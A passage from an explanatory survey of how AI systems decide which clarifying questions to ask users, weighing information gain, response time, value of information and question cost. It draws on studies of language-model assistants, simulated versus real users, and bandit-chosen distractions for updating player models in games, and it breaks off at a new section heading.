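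Another way to handle near-ties is to let people answer "About Equal", which earlier work had found to speed up learning. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a software library for learning preferences from comparisons, includes this option. A traveller who says that two journeys are about equal reveals something that a forced choice would hide. The library also includes a method that looks for two plausible sets of preferences that disagree, then shows the person what the robot would do under each.

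### Information per second

A question can be easy in this sense and still take a long time to read. A choice between two options also can't yield more than one bit, however well the system picks them. Asking someone to rank several options can yield more, but it takes more work. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, therefore compare questions by their *information rate*:

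$$R = \frac{\text{information gain}}{\text{expected cost}}$$

They measure cost in seconds. (Some bandit algorithms use a related ratio, with regret in place of time.)

Their system learned to tell words with positive connotations from words with negative ones. It could ask a person to label one word, to pick the most positive or most negative word from a list and label it, or to rank the whole list and mark where the positive words end. Four words have 24 possible orders and five places for the dividing line, so a ranking has 120 possible answers and can carry up to $\log_2 120$, or about 6.9 bits. (The researchers' own table says 4.3, which doesn't match their formula.)

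To find out how long these questions take, they recruited people online and timed them on lists of two to eight words. After attention checks, they kept data from 83 people for picking and 63 for ranking. The average time in seconds for a list of $n$ words was close to

$$t_{\text{pick}} = 4.01 + 0.63n \qquad t_{\text{rank}} = -0.32 + 4.41n$$

Each extra word therefore added about seven times as much time to ranking as to picking. Individual times varied a lot, and list length explained only 11% of the variation in picking times and 37% in ranking times.

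The researchers then measured how many questions the system needed to classify words with 75% accuracy. Simulated people answered the questions with scores from an existing dataset of word ratings. The last column of the table shows the number of questions multiplied by the time per question.

| Question | Most bits possible | Seconds per question | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
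| Label one word | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick from four words and label | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and divide | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking reduced the number of questions by 85% but total time by only 42%, and picking from four words was slightly faster overall. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues compared information rates across list lengths and found that picking did best with three words, while ranking kept improving up to ten, the longest list they considered. They report that choosing questions by information rate reduced learning time by more than 57% compared with labels alone.

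That figure depends on some response times that nobody measured. The participants ranked at most eight words, so the formula's 44 seconds for ranking ten is an extrapolation. They also answered no questions that asked only for a label, so the time for those is an estimate too. Such assumptions affect which question is best. With a different model of response times, the researchers found that picking from two words would be best.

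Answering time also doesn't fully measure how much a question bothers someone, because even a short question may break their concentration. If each interruption added the equivalent of ten seconds to every question in the table, picking would take 129 minutes in total and ranking 87, so the longer questions would be clearly better. This might hold when an assistant interrupts someone during other work, but less so when someone has sat down to answer a series of questions.

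### Building better questions

A system also needs to find the best question to ask. An assistant with a catalogue of 500 hotels could ask a user to compare any of 124,750 pairs, and calculating the information gain of each takes time. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) construct the ideal pair directly. If the system can offer only existing items, it looks for the pair closest to that ideal.

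Their method treats each item as a point in a space of features and assumes that people prefer items closer to their own ideal point. The best pair to ask about has its midpoint at the system's current estimate of that ideal, so that both answers are equally likely. The two options differ along the direction in which the estimate is least certain. Suppose the assistant estimates that the traveller's ideal hotel costs $120 a night and is one kilometre from the station, but the price estimate is much less certain than the distance. The assistant might then offer two hotels one kilometre away, at $90 and $150.

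How far apart the prices should be depends on how people make mistakes. With a fixed amount of noise, the Bradley–Terry model makes answers more reliable as the gap widens, so the system tends to choose extreme pairs. Nadagouda and colleagues argue that people also become unreliable when two options have too little in common. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the distances of the options from the person's ideal, their model is

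$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_B^2 - r_A^2}{\sigma_0\sqrt{r_A^4 + r_B^4}}\right)$$

where $\sigma_0$ sets the amount of noise and $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve that turns a score into a probability. The denominator grows as the options move away from the ideal, so the same difference counts for less. Under this model a moderate gap gains the most information.

On artificial data, the constructed questions led to faster learning than random ones. They also did better than an earlier construction method when answers were noisy, and about as well when there was little noise. The researchers also tested the version for existing items on summaries of Reddit posts, using the preferences of one person from the dataset. It predicted that person's choices about as well as a search through every pair, and selected questions much faster. This mostly saves computing, but it also helps the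 person if they would otherwise have to wait for the next question. The experiments measure how fast the system learns, so they don't show whether people answer less reliably when options are very different.

Better search doesn't help if the assistant's belief is wrong. Suppose an employer paid for all the traveller's past bookings. The traveller chose fast trains every time, and the assistant is now 99% sure that they care more about time than money. It calculates that the booking question would gain only 0.01 bits instead of 0.27, so it probably won't ask, even if the traveller is paying for this trip.

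*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem for robots that learn from demonstrations. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but pay little attention to how close it gets to a person. The robot then draws the wrong conclusion about distance. Merker and colleagues use an earlier method to detect which features the demonstrations neglected, and edit the robot's belief before it asks anything. They keep what the robot learned about the well-demonstrated features, discard what it learned about the neglected ones, and assume that irrelevant objects matter very little. When the robot then chooses questions by information gain, it asks about the neglected features because those are the ones it is uncertain about.

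In simulations with 20 combinations of neglected features, the robot's behaviour scored 13.0% higher after five questions than with the unedited belief, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest improvement for any combination was 30.8%, after four questions. When the method wrongly classified a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, the robot lost useful information and started from a worse position.

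The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. In a study with 12 people, the edited belief and these explanations each significantly improved what the robot had learned after ten questions, and they worked better together. The explanations also made the questions easier and lowered the participants' reported workload. But the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with people when the robot has to detect those features itself.

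Explanations can also narrow people's attention too much. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked being the one to balance the features. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations improved performance at first, but it declined as the questions continued. The robot was learning more about the neglected feature but not how to weigh it against the rest.

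### What the time taken to answer reveals

Response time, which Martín-Urcelay and colleagues treat as a burden, can also provide information. People tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and take longer when they are nearly indifferent. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this pattern to learn more from each comparison without asking anything extra.

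They rely on a psychological model called a *drift-diffusion model*. The person's evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better option, with random fluctuations on the way. The speed of the drift is the difference in value, $u$. The person chooses one option when the evidence reaches $a$ and the other when it reaches $-a$, so a more cautious person has a larger $a$. The model gives

$$P(\text{first option}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2au}} \qquad \text{average decision time} = \frac{a}{u}\tanh(au)$$

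The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a scale of $2a$. If a choice counts as 1 for the first option and −1 for the second, the average choice is $\tanh(au)$. Dividing this average by the average decision time gives $u/a$, which measures how strong the preference is.

The following numbers use $a = 1$ and show when the time is useful.

| Difference in value $u$ | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time (seconds) |
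|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

A system that sees only choices would need many repetitions to distinguish the last two rows, because the person almost always picks the same option in both. But the decision takes about twice as long in one row as in the other. For the two weak preferences, the times are almost identical and the choices are more useful. Li and colleagues also conclude that response times help most when preferences are strong and add little when they are weak.

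They tested the idea with three existing datasets of people's choices and response times, two about snacks and one about risky choices involving food. For each participant, they fitted the model and then simulated an algorithm that had a limited amount of the person's time to find their favourite option. The algorithm made fewer mistakes when it used response times as well as choices. Among the versions that used only choices, one that concentrated on close comparisons did worse than one that didn't. Close comparisons take people longer, and the algorithm can't know in advance which ones will be close.

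The simulated people behaved exactly as the fitted model predicts, so these results show what response times can add if the model is right. Real response times also include time spent reading the question and moving a hand to the mouse. Li and colleagues assume this extra time is the same for every question. Their method worked about as well when they didn't subtract it, but the assumption is less plausible for an assistant whose questions range from three words to a list of itineraries.

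Distraction is a larger difficulty. If the traveller's phone rings while they are choosing between two trains, the assistant may conclude from the delay that they hardly care which they take. If they quickly click at random to dismiss the question, it may infer a strong preference. Li and colleagues suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable responses, but that would add the kind of monitoring that Horvitz and Apacible's models could largely do without.

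## Deciding whether a question is worth its cost

The *value of information* of a question is how much the system expects the answer to improve its decision. It has the same units as the decision's payoff, so a designer can compare it directly with the question penalty. The system should ask only if the value exceeds the penalty. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, and credits Rao and Daumé with using it to rank clarifying questions in 2018.

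Let $U(\theta, a)$ be what action $a$ is worth to someone with preferences $\theta$. The best action under belief $b$ then has an expected payoff of

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta, a)$$

and the value of information is

$$\text{VoI} = \sum_o P(o)\,V(b_o) - V(b)$$

where $b_o$ is the belief after answer $o$. If the price is $c$, the system asks when $\text{VoI} > c$. When several questions pass this test, it asks the one with the largest difference.

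In the travel example, an assistant that doesn't ask books the fast journey, which is right with probability 0.6 and therefore worth 6 on average. If it asks whether time or money matters more, it hears "time" with probability 0.56. The fast journey is then right with probability 0.857. It hears "money" with probability 0.44 and books the slow journey, which is right with probability 0.727. The expected payoff after asking is

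$$0.56 \times 8.57 + 0.44 \times 7.27 = 8$$

so the question is worth 2.

| | Booking question | Seat question |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.27 bits | 1 bit |
| Expected payoff without asking | 6 | 0.1 |
| Expected payoff after asking | 8 | 0.2 |
| Value of information | 2 | 0.1 |

The seat question yields more bits than the booking question but is worth only a twentieth as much. The expected cost of interrupting this traveller was $2.52 during steady typing and $0.84 twenty minutes later. The assistant should therefore wait until then to ask the booking question and shouldn't ask about the seat at all.

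No series of questions about time and money can be worth more than 4, because knowing both for certain would raise the payoff only from 6 to 10. The assistant can therefore rule out any question whose burden exceeds 4, even if it doesn't know how reliable the answers are. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses a related quantity, expected regret, to model when people choose to ask for clarification.

Before subtracting the burden of asking, the value of information is never negative, because the system can always ignore the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this for a system that updates its belief by Bayes' rule and has the same actions available before and after the answer. The value is zero when no answer would change the action. For example, if the assistant were already 90% sure that time mattered more, the answer "money" would lower that only to 69%, and it would still book the fast journey,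 so the question would have no value even though it would yield 0.10 bits.

### Looking only one question ahead

A value of zero can be misleading when the system can ask more than once. Suppose the traveller has answered "time", so the assistant is 85.7% sure that they prefer to save time, and it could check by asking again in different words. Assume that the two answers are independent given the preference, so someone who misread the first version still has the usual 80% chance of answering the second correctly. The assistant books the fast journey if the traveller says "time" again, but it also does so if they say "money", because that only lowers the probability back to 60%. Asking once more is therefore worth 0, and a rule that considers only the next question stops here if asking burdens the traveller at all.

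Two repeats can change the booking. The traveller says "money" both times with probability 0.126, which makes it 72.7% likely that money matters more. Switching to the slow journey then raises the expected payoff from 2.73 to 7.27. The two repeats together are therefore worth

$$0.126 \times (7.27 - 2.73) \approx 0.57$$

The assistant can also skip the second repeat if the first one confirms "time". It would then ask an average of about 1.29 more questions, so the plan is worthwhile if each question costs less than roughly 0.44.

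The same problem arises when the answer to one question affects which question to ask next. Knowing whether the traveller is going alone may not change the booking, but it helps the assistant decide whether to ask about a child's seat. M R and colleagues make this point about clarifying questions in general. Planning further ahead would fix the problem, but with five possible questions and two answers to each, the assistant must consider 10 updated beliefs to look one question ahead and 1,000 to look three ahead. Most methods for language models therefore look only one question ahead.

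### A one-step rule for language models

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models apply the one-step rule during a conversation. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The model estimates how likely each possible intention is, given the conversation so far.
2. It proposes a few questions with fixed answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is. It then adds each possible answer to the conversation in turn and estimates the probabilities of the intentions again.
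4. The program uses these estimates to calculate the value of each question and subtracts the price.
5. If the best question has a positive result, the program asks it and returns to the first step. Otherwise, or when it reaches a limit on the number of questions, it acts.

In the third step, the new probabilities come from the model's judgement instead of Bayes' rule, so they may not be consistent with the old ones. If a model gave a probability of 0.9 to whichever priority the traveller named, the booking question would appear to be worth 3 instead of 2. A model that becomes too confident after every answer will ask too many questions.

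The researchers used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025, on four tasks. In the first, the model had to identify one of 100 animals with yes-or-no questions, and a correct guess earned a reward of 1. In the second, it again used yes-or-no questions, this time to choose among 15 diseases based on real conversations between doctors and patients, and a correct diagnosis earned 10. In the third, the model was given a user's choices from five earlier rounds of flight selection and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. The fourth was a shopping task in which the researchers removed details from the request, so a red Adidas T-shirt in medium became a T-shirt.

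They compared the rule with four alternatives: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needed to, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They report that the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, with gains of up to 1.36 points. The comparison was demanding because they tried several question counts and confidence thresholds and used the best setting for each penalty for asking. The rule did especially well on the flight task with GPT-4.1, where it asked an average of 1.5 questions and earned the same reward as a fixed policy that asked four.

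An alternative did better in five of the comparisons in the published tables. Three of these are close enough that the researchers may have counted them as ties. The other two come from a test of five different penalties for asking a question, run on the animal and medical games with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Price per question | Best alternative | Its score | Score of the rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
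| 0.01 | Confidence threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | Confidence threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | Confidence threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The abstract places the gain of 1.36 in "high-cost settings", but it occurred at the middle price, and the rule lost at both higher prices. For the same model, games and price, the appendix reports a lead of only 0.26, with 4.05 for the rule and 3.79 for the best alternative.

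In the last row of the table, where the price is 0.20, the model did worse than a system that never asks. This suggests that it overestimated the value of its questions, since asking only when the expected gain exceeds the price should do at least as well on average as never asking, provided the estimates are accurate.

The animal game gives another reason to suspect this. If all 100 animals are equally likely, a yes-or-no answer can at best double the chance of a correct guess, from 1% to 2%, so a system that looks only one question ahead should value its first question at 0.01. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, a system that estimated this value exactly would give up without asking anything. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the model estimated the value of its first question at 0.26. This overestimate probably helped offset the error of looking only one question ahead, because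 it kept the model asking long enough to narrow down the animal. But designers can't rely on the two errors cancelling out, and at higher penalties they apparently didn't.

The same example shows why the stakes matter. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the rule stopped after eight questions about the animal, although the model was only 55% confident. A 90% confidence threshold would have required seventeen. For the diagnosis, the threshold stopped after nine questions and gave the wrong disease, while the rule continued to thirteen and changed the diagnosis. The rule should behave this way when a correct diagnosis is worth ten times as much as correctly identifying the animal, but these two conversations were chosen as an illustration.

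Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because it needs no confidence threshold. However, it does need a penalty for asking a question. They chose its size themselves and made it the same for every question. They acknowledge that this is a simplification and leave measuring the burden on real users to later work. A designer who adopts the rule no longer has to tune a threshold but has to find out how much a question burdens the user, which is harder to test.

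### Asking first or accepting a correction

An assistant can also learn by making a proposal and letting the person correct it. Suppose the traveller sees each booking before it becomes final and always notices when it is wrong. Let $k$ be what a correction costs them. If the assistant books the fast journey without asking, the traveller has to correct it 40% of the time. Asking first reduces this to 20%. The expected payoffs are

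$$\text{book first: } 10 - 0.4k \qquad \text{ask first: } 10 - c - 0.2k$$

Asking first is better only if $c < 0.2k$, that is, if a correction costs the traveller more than five times as much as a question. If the assistant immediately buys a non-refundable ticket, correction isn't possible and the question is again worth 2.

REVOIR, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, makes this comparison. For each plausible intention, it simulates the user's answer to a question and their correction of a draft, then estimates how good the next response would be. It sets the chance of a correction at one minus the probability of the most likely intention. For the traveller, that chance would be 0.4.

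The researchers tested the method on questions with several valid readings, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. A simulated user had one reading in mind, and a language model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The conversation ended after the first answer in one version of the task, while in the other the user could reject the answer and explain what they had meant. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. REVOIR and the version that used information gain had the same limits on how many words they and the user could exchange without a penalty.

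| Method | Questions when the first answer is final | Score | Questions and corrections when the user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.2 | 0.550 | 3.6 | 0.569 |
| REVOIR with information gain | 8.2 | 0.529 | 9.3 | 0.556 |
| Ask until entropy is low | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Prompted model | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |

Only REVOIR needed less from the user when corrections were possible. The second row most directly compares value of information with information gain, because the two versions differ only in what they optimize. The information-gain version asked more questions and gave slightly worse answers. It kept reducing its uncertainty after doing so had stopped improving the answer.

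The differences in score are small, however. The same model scored 0.495 without asking any questions and 0.619 when given the correct answer. With corrections available, REVOIR and the prompted model scored almost the same, so REVOIR's advantage was making fewer demands on the user.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, often answered the ambiguous question for every reading, listing the actors from all the versions of the film. With some reasoning, these answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. The scoring didn't penalize length, so it may overstate how good the long answers were, but reading a few extra lines can be less trouble than answering a question. An assistant can't use this approach to buy a train ticket, though it could show the traveller both journeys.

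### Answers that help with later tasks

If the traveller takes ten similar trips and their priority stays the same, one answer about time or money improves each booking by 2 on average, so it is worth 20. The seat answer is worth 1, enough to justify a question that costs $0.84. These totals assume that the assistant learns nothing from the trips. If it could tell from the traveller's reaction to the first trip whether they cared more about time or money, the question would improve only the first booking and be worth 2.

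A system that values each question by the current task alone can miss such preferences indefinitely. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, give the example of a seat preference that improves each flight booking by 0.05 but costs 0.15 to ask about. The question loses 0.10 whenever the system considers it for one flight, so it never asks. Over four flights, the answer would have gained 0.20 and more than repaid its cost. They therefore value a question by

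$$\sum_k \Delta U_k - C$$

where $\Delta U_k$ is the expected improvement in future task $k$. The cost $C$ covers both the effort of answering and the risk of disclosing something private, and the user pays it only once.

One method first has a language model, Qwen3-8B, suggest up to ten user preferences that are still unknown and estimate how often each kind of task will come up. A separate program then calculates how much each answer would improve the choices in a few sample tasks. It multiplies this improvement by the expected number of tasks, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks the question with the highest net benefit relative to that penalty. After each answer, it recalculates the value of the remaining questions, since knowing which cabin class someone prefers may make their seat preference less useful.

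The researchers tested this on simulated users with 27 preferences each, about half of which the assistant didn't know at the start. The tasks came from 16 families, including flights, restaurants, gifts and meetings. The table shows averages for 180 users over ten tasks. The net score subtracts weighted penalties for effort and disclosure.

| Policy | Questions | Score on tasks | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
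| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.289 | 6.289 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 7.263 | 4.918 |
| Value for the current task | 2.0 | 6.853 | 6.664 |
| Value for future tasks | 3.7 | 7.109 | 6.755 |
| Best choice with hindsight | 2.1 | 7.265 | 7.058 |

Asking every question scored worse than asking none once the score included the cost of asking. Counting future tasks raised the net score by only 0.091 over the current-task rule, and the difference was not quite significant after correction for multiple comparisons ($p = 0.0615$). The last row comes from a program that had access to the users' answers and the future tasks. It asked about as many questions as the current-task rule but chose much better ones.

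The new method's advantage was clearer over twenty tasks. Among the missing preferences that were worth learning and that the assistant could ask about within its limit, 34.4% were worth a question only because they would be used repeatedly. The current-task rule learned 5.1% of these, while the new method learned 80.3%. For the 120 users who had at least one such preference, the new method's net score was significantly higher, by 0.263. But the program with hindsight learned only 44.9% of these preferences, so the new method was probably asking about many that weren't worth the trouble.

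Wang and colleagues also tested their method without the cost of asking in its calculation. The method then asked 1.79 times as many questions. Its task score rose by 0.070, but its net score, which still subtracted the cost of each question, fell by 0.257 to 6.498. That is lower than the current-task rule's score, so in this test ignoring the cost of questions did more harm than ignoring later tasks. The fall would have been smaller if the researchers had assigned lower costs to the questions.

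An assistant can take future tasks into account and still wait to ask. The program with hindsight never asked about these reusable preferences before a task needed them, although its tie-breaking rule favoured waiting. An assistant can therefore wait until the traveller books a flight to ask about seats, as long as it counts later flights when deciding whether to ask. Waiting avoids questions about flights that never happen.

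The forecasts of future tasks contributed little. When the researchers instead assumed that every kind of task was equally likely, the net score was practically unchanged, at 6.760. Their simulated tasks may have been too evenly spread for a forecast to help. A better test would use someone who flies every week and never books restaurants, or someone whose preferences change.

### What simulated users can show

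Simulated users let researchers measure things that are almost impossible to observe in people. Wang and colleagues could calculate exactly how much each unasked question would have helped, because they had written down every preference in advance. They could also test several policies on the same user without the user remembering earlier questions. Simulation is a good way to test whether an algorithm works when its assumptions hold.

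Simulated users can't show how much a question annoys or interrupts a person, because a program doesn't get annoyed and has nothing else to do. They also tend to be unusually helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start and rarely seemed unsure. When the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for similarity to people, while one group of people scored 92.7 when measured against the others.

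Simulated users can bias estimates of a question's value in either direction. Asking looks more useful than it is when the simulated user can always answer, and less useful when the first message includes everything, because there is less left to ask about. Zhou and colleagues found that assistants succeeded more often with simulators than with people.

A fixed discount wouldn't correct for this. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria work on retail tasks from the same benchmark. Simulated users overstated assistants' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Success rates also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the user, which is more than many of the differences between methods for choosing questions. The simulators were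 least realistic for speakers of Indian English and African American English.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested two weaknesses of their simulator. In the first test, it answered one clarifying question in five with a dismissal such as "Just go with your best guess." When the first answer was final, REVOIR still gave the best answers with both models they tried. This tests whether the method can cope with missing answers, but not whether a person would mind the questions.

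They also asked nine people to read finished conversations and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. These people agreed with the simulator in 72 of 89 cases. They nearly always agreed when the simulator accepted an answer, but they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections. In six of the ten rejections they disagreed with, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users might therefore miss some mistakes that the simulator corrected, and the case for acting first and waiting for a correction depends on the user noticing the mistake.

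### Tests with real people

M R and colleagues trained their image assistant entirely with simulated users, then tested it with people. They rewarded it at the end of each practice conversation for the missing details it had recovered, so a question could earn credit by leading to a better question later, which a one-step calculation would miss. They varied the patience of the simulated users, so the assistant had to learn to ask the important questions first.

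In a preregistered study of 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant matched the reference pictures significantly better than the same model before training, while asking fewer questions and taking less time. This is good evidence that a questioning strategy learned from simulated users can work with real ones. But the participants could answer any question by looking at the picture in front of them, whereas someone choosing a holiday may not know what they want until they see the options.

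Answering a question may also change how people behave, which the value of information doesn't account for. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before seeing a recommendation. Two of the three recommendations broke a requirement in the instructions. For example, someone might say they wanted a professional to install their smart lock, and the assistant would arrange this but miss the one-week deadline.

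People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including the ones with mistakes. They were more likely to accept a mistake if it concerned a topic the assistant had asked about. Their general trust in the assistant didn't change, so a survey about trust could have missed the effect.

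With some invented numbers, the travel example shows how this could affect the decision to ask. Suppose 10% of bookings break some other requirement, such as arriving before nine, and each such mistake costs the traveller 10 unless they catch it. If they catch 60% of these mistakes when the assistant doesn't ask anything and 40% when it does, asking costs them an extra

$$0.1 \times (0.6 - 0.4) \times 10 = 0.2$$

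The booking question would still be worth 1.8. The value of the seat question would fall from 0.1 to −0.1, so asking it would do harm even if answering it were no trouble.

The effect could be smaller in real use, because participants were following a written brief and might check their own travel plans more carefully. The recommendations in the question group also reflected people's answers, so Zheng and colleagues can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a more personal recommendation. For an assistant that does both, the combined effect is what matters. The assistant could repeat the traveller's requirements next to the proposed booking, which would make mistakes easier to notice without another question.

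Neither of these experiments tested a rule that compares a question's value with its cost. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study always got two questions or none, and the image assistant had learned from practice when to stop. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) comes closer to testing the cost. Its researchers asked people which of two conversations between a user and an assistant was more tiring, then compared the judgements with the scores from their formula for the cost of questions. This can show whether the formula ranks conversations correctly. But the researchers note that it doesn't test the size of the costs, which the traveller's assistant needs in order to tell whether its question costs more or less than 2.

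## Choosing which disruption to make: bandit experiments in games

Games are a convenient place to test probes that aren't questions, because a program can easily add or remove objects and record everything the player does. An *experience manager* is a program that adapts a game to the person playing it. If someone fights a lot, for example, the manager may send more monsters. It relies on a *player model*, an estimate of how much the player likes each kind of activity.

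### How a game adapted to old preferences hides new ones

Vinogradov and Harrison (2022), in *Using Multi-Armed Bandits to Dynamically Update Player Models*, describe how a manager's model of a player can go wrong. Suppose a player who used to enjoy combat now wants to talk to people. The manager has filled the game with monsters, so the player keeps killing them. The manager counts each fight as a sign that the player likes combat and adds more monsters. Watching for longer doesn't help much, because the player has few chances to do anything else.

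In terms of Bayes' rule, the manager is using the wrong probabilities for the player's responses. If 90% of players who like combat would fight when surrounded by monsters, and so would 80% of the others, a fight multiplies the odds that this player likes combat by only 1.125. A manager that assumes only players who like combat will fight draws a much stronger conclusion. Yu, Guzdial and colleagues also note in *Adventures of AI Directors Early in the Development of Nightingale* that players sometimes engage with parts of a game they don't enjoy if the game doesn't adapt to them.

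Players may change what they want from a game quite often. Valls-Vargas, Ontañón and Zhu (2015), in *Exploring Player Trace Segmentation for Dynamic Play Style Prediction*, studied 55 college students playing an educational game set in a museum of fossils and minerals. Two researchers watched recordings and labelled each student's style in each of four quests as goal-seeking, exploring, uninterested or other. Only 14 kept one style throughout, although the sessions averaged just 21 minutes. Some of these changes may not be changes in preference, since a quest can push people towards one style, and "other" included players who were confused or hard to classify. The study also suggests that a manager should use an intermediate amount of history. A program predicted play styles best from segments of intermediate length, because a single minute contained too little information and a whole session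 mixed several styles.

Undoing the manager's changes to the game and starting again might disrupt the story, because some of those changes are part of it by then. Vinogradov and Harrison therefore propose adding *distractions* instead, which are objects that the manager adds only to test whether the player reacts to them. They have nothing to do with the quest, and the manager can remove them afterwards. In a town full of people to talk to, a distraction might be a book.

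### Distractions as a bandit problem

Each object in their game has an *action type*, which is the main thing a player does with it. The action type of a book is reading. Choosing a distraction becomes a bandit problem with one arm for each type:

1. Before the player's turn, the manager picks an action type.
2. It adds a distraction of that type to the room.
3. If the player interacts with the distraction, that arm earns a reward of 1. If the player uses another object or leaves the room, it earns 0.
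4. The manager removes the distraction and updates the arm's average reward, which is the number of times the player took up distractions of that type divided by the number of times the manager offered them.

For example, if the player has read six of the eight books offered, reading has an average reward of 0.75. The algorithm uses these averages only to choose the next distraction. The new player model comes from a separate count of everything the player has done since their preferences changed, including actions with ordinary objects. If 30 of 50 recorded actions were reading, reading has a 60% share in the model. The manager throws away the older records because it collected them in a game that favoured the old preferences.

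This assumes that the time of the change is available to the manager. Vinogradov and Harrison make that assumption in the 2022 experiment and add a delay of ten turns to represent the time the manager would need to detect the change.

### The 2022 experiment

Vinogradov and Harrison built a small text game with seven outdoor locations in a medieval town, where the player looks for an old lady's lost cat. The game has five action types: look, talk, touch, read and eat. The quest mostly involves talking, though the player can also look at and touch things. There is nothing to read or eat unless the manager adds it.

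The players were programs that each gave a preferred action type a weight of 11/15 and the other four types 1/15 each. The *goal-focused* player worked on the quest or wandered when it couldn't find an object of the type it was looking for. The *exploration-focused* player only wandered in that case, and also had a 10% chance each turn of moving on for no reason. The *novelty-focused* player gave an object's newness as much weight as its own preferences.

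With five action types, there are 20 ways to switch from one favourite to another. The researchers tested all of them, with 50 trials for each combination of player, manager and switch. Each trial had 90 turns with the old preference and 10 with the new one, followed by 100 turns in which the manager added distractions.

The researchers measured how far the player model was from the true weights with the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions and $M$ is their average, it is

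$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}$$

A model that still gave 11/15 to the old favourite would have a distance of 0.57 with natural logarithms, or 0.68 with base-2 logarithms. The table shows the average distance on the last turn when the new favourite was reading or eating and the old favourite was already available in the game.

| How the manager chose | Distractions per turn | Goal-focused | Exploration-focused | Novelty-focused |
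|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 0.585 | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| Type least represented nearby | 1 | 0.347 | 0.562 | 0.551 |
| Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.2) | 1 | 0.079 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
| UCB1-Tuned | 1 | 0.073 | 0.362 | 0.257 |
| Thompson sampling | 1 | 0.081 | 0.266 | 0.254 |
| One of every type | 5 | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.197 |

For the goal-focused player, random distractions left the model about as wrong as one that had missed the change. This player wants to read on 11 turns out of 15, but a random manager offers a book on only one turn in five, so the player can read on about 15% of turns. On many other turns, the player works on the quest, which often means talking, and the manager counts that as a preference for talking. The bandit algorithms avoid this because they soon offer books on most turns.

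A manager that offers the least represented type does better than one that chooses at random, but it ignores how the player reacts. Both reading and eating are missing from the game, so the manager keeps offering food to a player who wants to read.

The three bandit algorithms did about equally well. With five arms, 100 rounds may be too few for epsilon-greedy's theoretical disadvantage to matter. The researchers also chose ε = 0.2 and the tuned version of UCB after trying several alternatives, and ordinary UCB did much worse. A designer with a different game might not pick the right version in advance.

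Results for the exploration-focused player varied widely. With epsilon-greedy, the standard deviation of the distance was 0.433, larger than the average of 0.273. The researchers also averaged the player models from repeated trials before measuring the distance, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. The model of any one player was therefore probably less accurate than these figures suggest.

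When the player's new favourite was already available in the game, the bandits did little better than random distractions. For a goal-focused player switching between two available types, the distance was 0.097 with random distractions and between 0.087 and 0.092 with the bandits. The least-represented rule did slightly better, at 0.064. When a novelty-focused player switched from a missing type to an available one, the distractions made the model less accurate soon after they began, because the player reacted to their novelty. Vinogradov and Harrison argue that a manager wouldn't need to intervene in these cases, since the player can already do what they want.

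### Learning the favourite and then exaggerating it

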